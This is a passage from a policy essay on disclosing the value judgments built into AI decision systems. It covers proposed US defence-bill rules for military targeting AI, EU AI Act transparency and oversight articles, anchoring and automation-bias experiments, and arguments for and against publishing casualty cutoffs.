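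Brian Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, wants Congress to go further and require the military to respond to credible evidence of grave civilian harm by suspending the system in similar missions, allowing an independent review and publicly explaining the system's role. He borrows the idea from software companies that halt new releases once failures pass an agreed level. Congress would have to decide what counts as "grave", and a cutoff of 10 deaths would be far stricter than one of 100, but the cutoff would at least be public.

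The House provision would extend a policy that now covers autonomous weapons to planning and target selection. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes one analyst calling this a "big change". The Senate version relies heavily on the Pentagon's testing office, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two thirds, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) reports that a July vote to take up the Senate bill failed despite a majority of 50 to 46. The two chambers must also agree on a single text before any of these provisions can become law.

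### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including software that sorts emergency patients or helps decide who gets public benefits. Two of its articles concern what users can see and do.

- Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output. The instructions must cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight.
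- Article 14 requires a design that people can effectively oversee. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware that they may trust it too much, and override or stop it.

Suppose a hospital buys triage software whose developer treated a missed emergency as ten times as bad as a false alarm. Under article 13, the hospital should learn how accurate the software is, and under article 14, a nurse should be able to overrule it. Neither article expressly requires the developer to disclose the ten-to-one ratio. If the instructions reported missed emergencies and false alarms separately, the hospital could at least weigh them using its own ratio.

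Annex IV, a less prominent part of the law, comes closer. It requires developers' technical documents to include what the system is designed to optimise for and the main design choices. However, developers keep these documents for regulators, and hospitals and patients have no general right to see them. Developers could copy this information into the instructions with little effort, and users would then learn much more about the values in the system.

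The duties in articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They will apply to AI in products such as machinery from 2 August 2028. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* explains that the delay is meant to leave time for technical standards.

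The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could therefore buy a program to recommend targets and not have to comply with either article, while a town hall will need to comply with both for a program that helps decide benefit claims.

### Anchoring and over-reliance

These laws assume that people who see a number can judge it independently. Experiments give some reason for doubt.

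In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the share of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 per cent after a 10 and 45 per cent after a 65. In 2006 Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack reported a similar effect among German legal professionals, who rolled loaded dice before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a 3 proposed about five months on average, and those who rolled a 9 about eight.

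Dorsey's worry that a casualty cutoff anchors commanders is therefore plausible, but neither experiment tests it directly. The dice had no bearing on the lawyers' case, whereas a cutoff reflects what senior commanders will tolerate, so officers who move toward it may simply be following orders. Where there is time, an official could write down how much harm the target would justify before seeing the cutoff or the estimate.

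Over-reliance on automated advice is a separate problem. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with the help of a usually reliable computer aid. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without it, although both groups had accurate gauges. People can also trust a program too little. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who saw an algorithm make mistakes often chose a human forecaster instead, even when the algorithm had done better.

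Time pressure probably makes it harder to check a recommendation. In a sworn statement that Just Security quotes, a Pentagon official described strikes on 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, or about one every three minutes, with help from Maven and the chatbot Grok. Several teams can work at once, but a person who approves targets at that pace has little time to ask what assumptions are behind each recommendation.

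Training people to catch errors would not solve the problem for value parameters. The students could have noticed the computer's mistake by looking at a gauge, but overseers have no comparable reading to check a weight against.

### Outrage and trust

Officials may also keep quiet because the public punishes candour. Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested this in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000) with a story about a hospital administrator. In one version, he chose between saving a five-year-old boy who needed a liver transplant and keeping $1 million for equipment and salaries. In the other, he chose between two boys who both needed one.

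People thought better of an administrator who deliberated for a long time over which of two boys to save, but worse of one who deliberated over whether to save a boy or money, even if he saved the boy. Tetlock calls the second kind of choice a taboo trade-off, because merely considering it offends people. The money could also have saved lives by paying for better equipment. An official might therefore cause less outrage by describing what else the money would do, which is also more informative.

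The economist Kip Viscusi found a similar reaction in mock jurors who read about car makers that had left out a safety feature. Jurors tended to award higher damages against a company that had compared the feature's cost with the value of the lives at risk, and using a higher value of life could raise the damages further. This gives companies a bad incentive, because the one that values lives most in its written analysis may pay the most in damages.

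Disclosing values can also affect trust in experts. In a 2017 study, Kevin Elliott and colleagues showed Americans a statement by a fictional scientist about the safety of BPA, a chemical in some plastics. A scientist who disclosed values could seem less credible than one who did not, but the effect depended on whether readers shared those values and whether the scientist's conclusion went against them. For example, an expert who prioritizes economic growth but still finds a chemical dangerous may be easier to believe.

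Some loss of trust may be appropriate if people trusted a cost-benefit figure only because they mistakenly thought it contained no value judgments. Stating the value judgments also lets people reject them without rejecting the evidence used in the analysis.

### Objections to disclosure

A serious objection to publishing a cutoff during a war is that an enemy who knows officers may risk 20 civilians could keep 21 beside every command post. The objection is stronger for a cutoff of zero, which a single civilian exceeds, and weaker under the American procedure, which allows strikes above the cutoff with higher approval. The danger also fades with time. The limit of 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq is now public, and knowing it seems unlikely to help anyone fight the United States today.

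*When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, suggests that states should disclose how they test AI systems and assess whether they comply with the law, while protecting sensitive operational information. This would reveal a good deal about accuracy but could still leave out the number of deaths treated as acceptable.

A better compromise is to disclose that number to cleared overseers during the war and to the public afterwards. Members of the defence committees already receive classified briefings, and they can cut funds or change the law. They can't discuss the briefings with voters or most outside experts, and some may prefer not to know. Still, they are more independent than the Pentagon staff who would audit systems under Schiff's bill, because those staff work for the department that sets the rules. Civilian systems, such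 as those used for floods, rarely need such secrecy because they usually have no adversary who could exploit the number.

People may also treat a stated limit as an entitlement. Dorsey warns that officers may stop trying to reduce the harm once a strike is within the limit, and a drug company that knows NICE's cutoff can price its drug to fall just below it. But officers need to know the limit to do their job, and a company could work out a secret cutoff from NICE's past decisions. Secrecy would mostly keep the number from people who might object to it. Requiring officers to explain why they could not reduce the expected harm further, even when it is below the limit, would address the problem more directly.

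Vagueness can also be useful. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that people who disagree about principles can often agree on a particular decision if nobody makes them state their reasons. One councillor may reject any price on life and another may value a prevented death at £6 million, yet both can vote for flood plan A. Asking them to publish a figure could start an unnecessary argument.

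The council could avoid that argument by recording only that it puts the value above the break-even figure of £5 million. This works for one vote, but a program that ranks hundreds of projects needs an exact figure, which the programmer will have to choose if the council won't.
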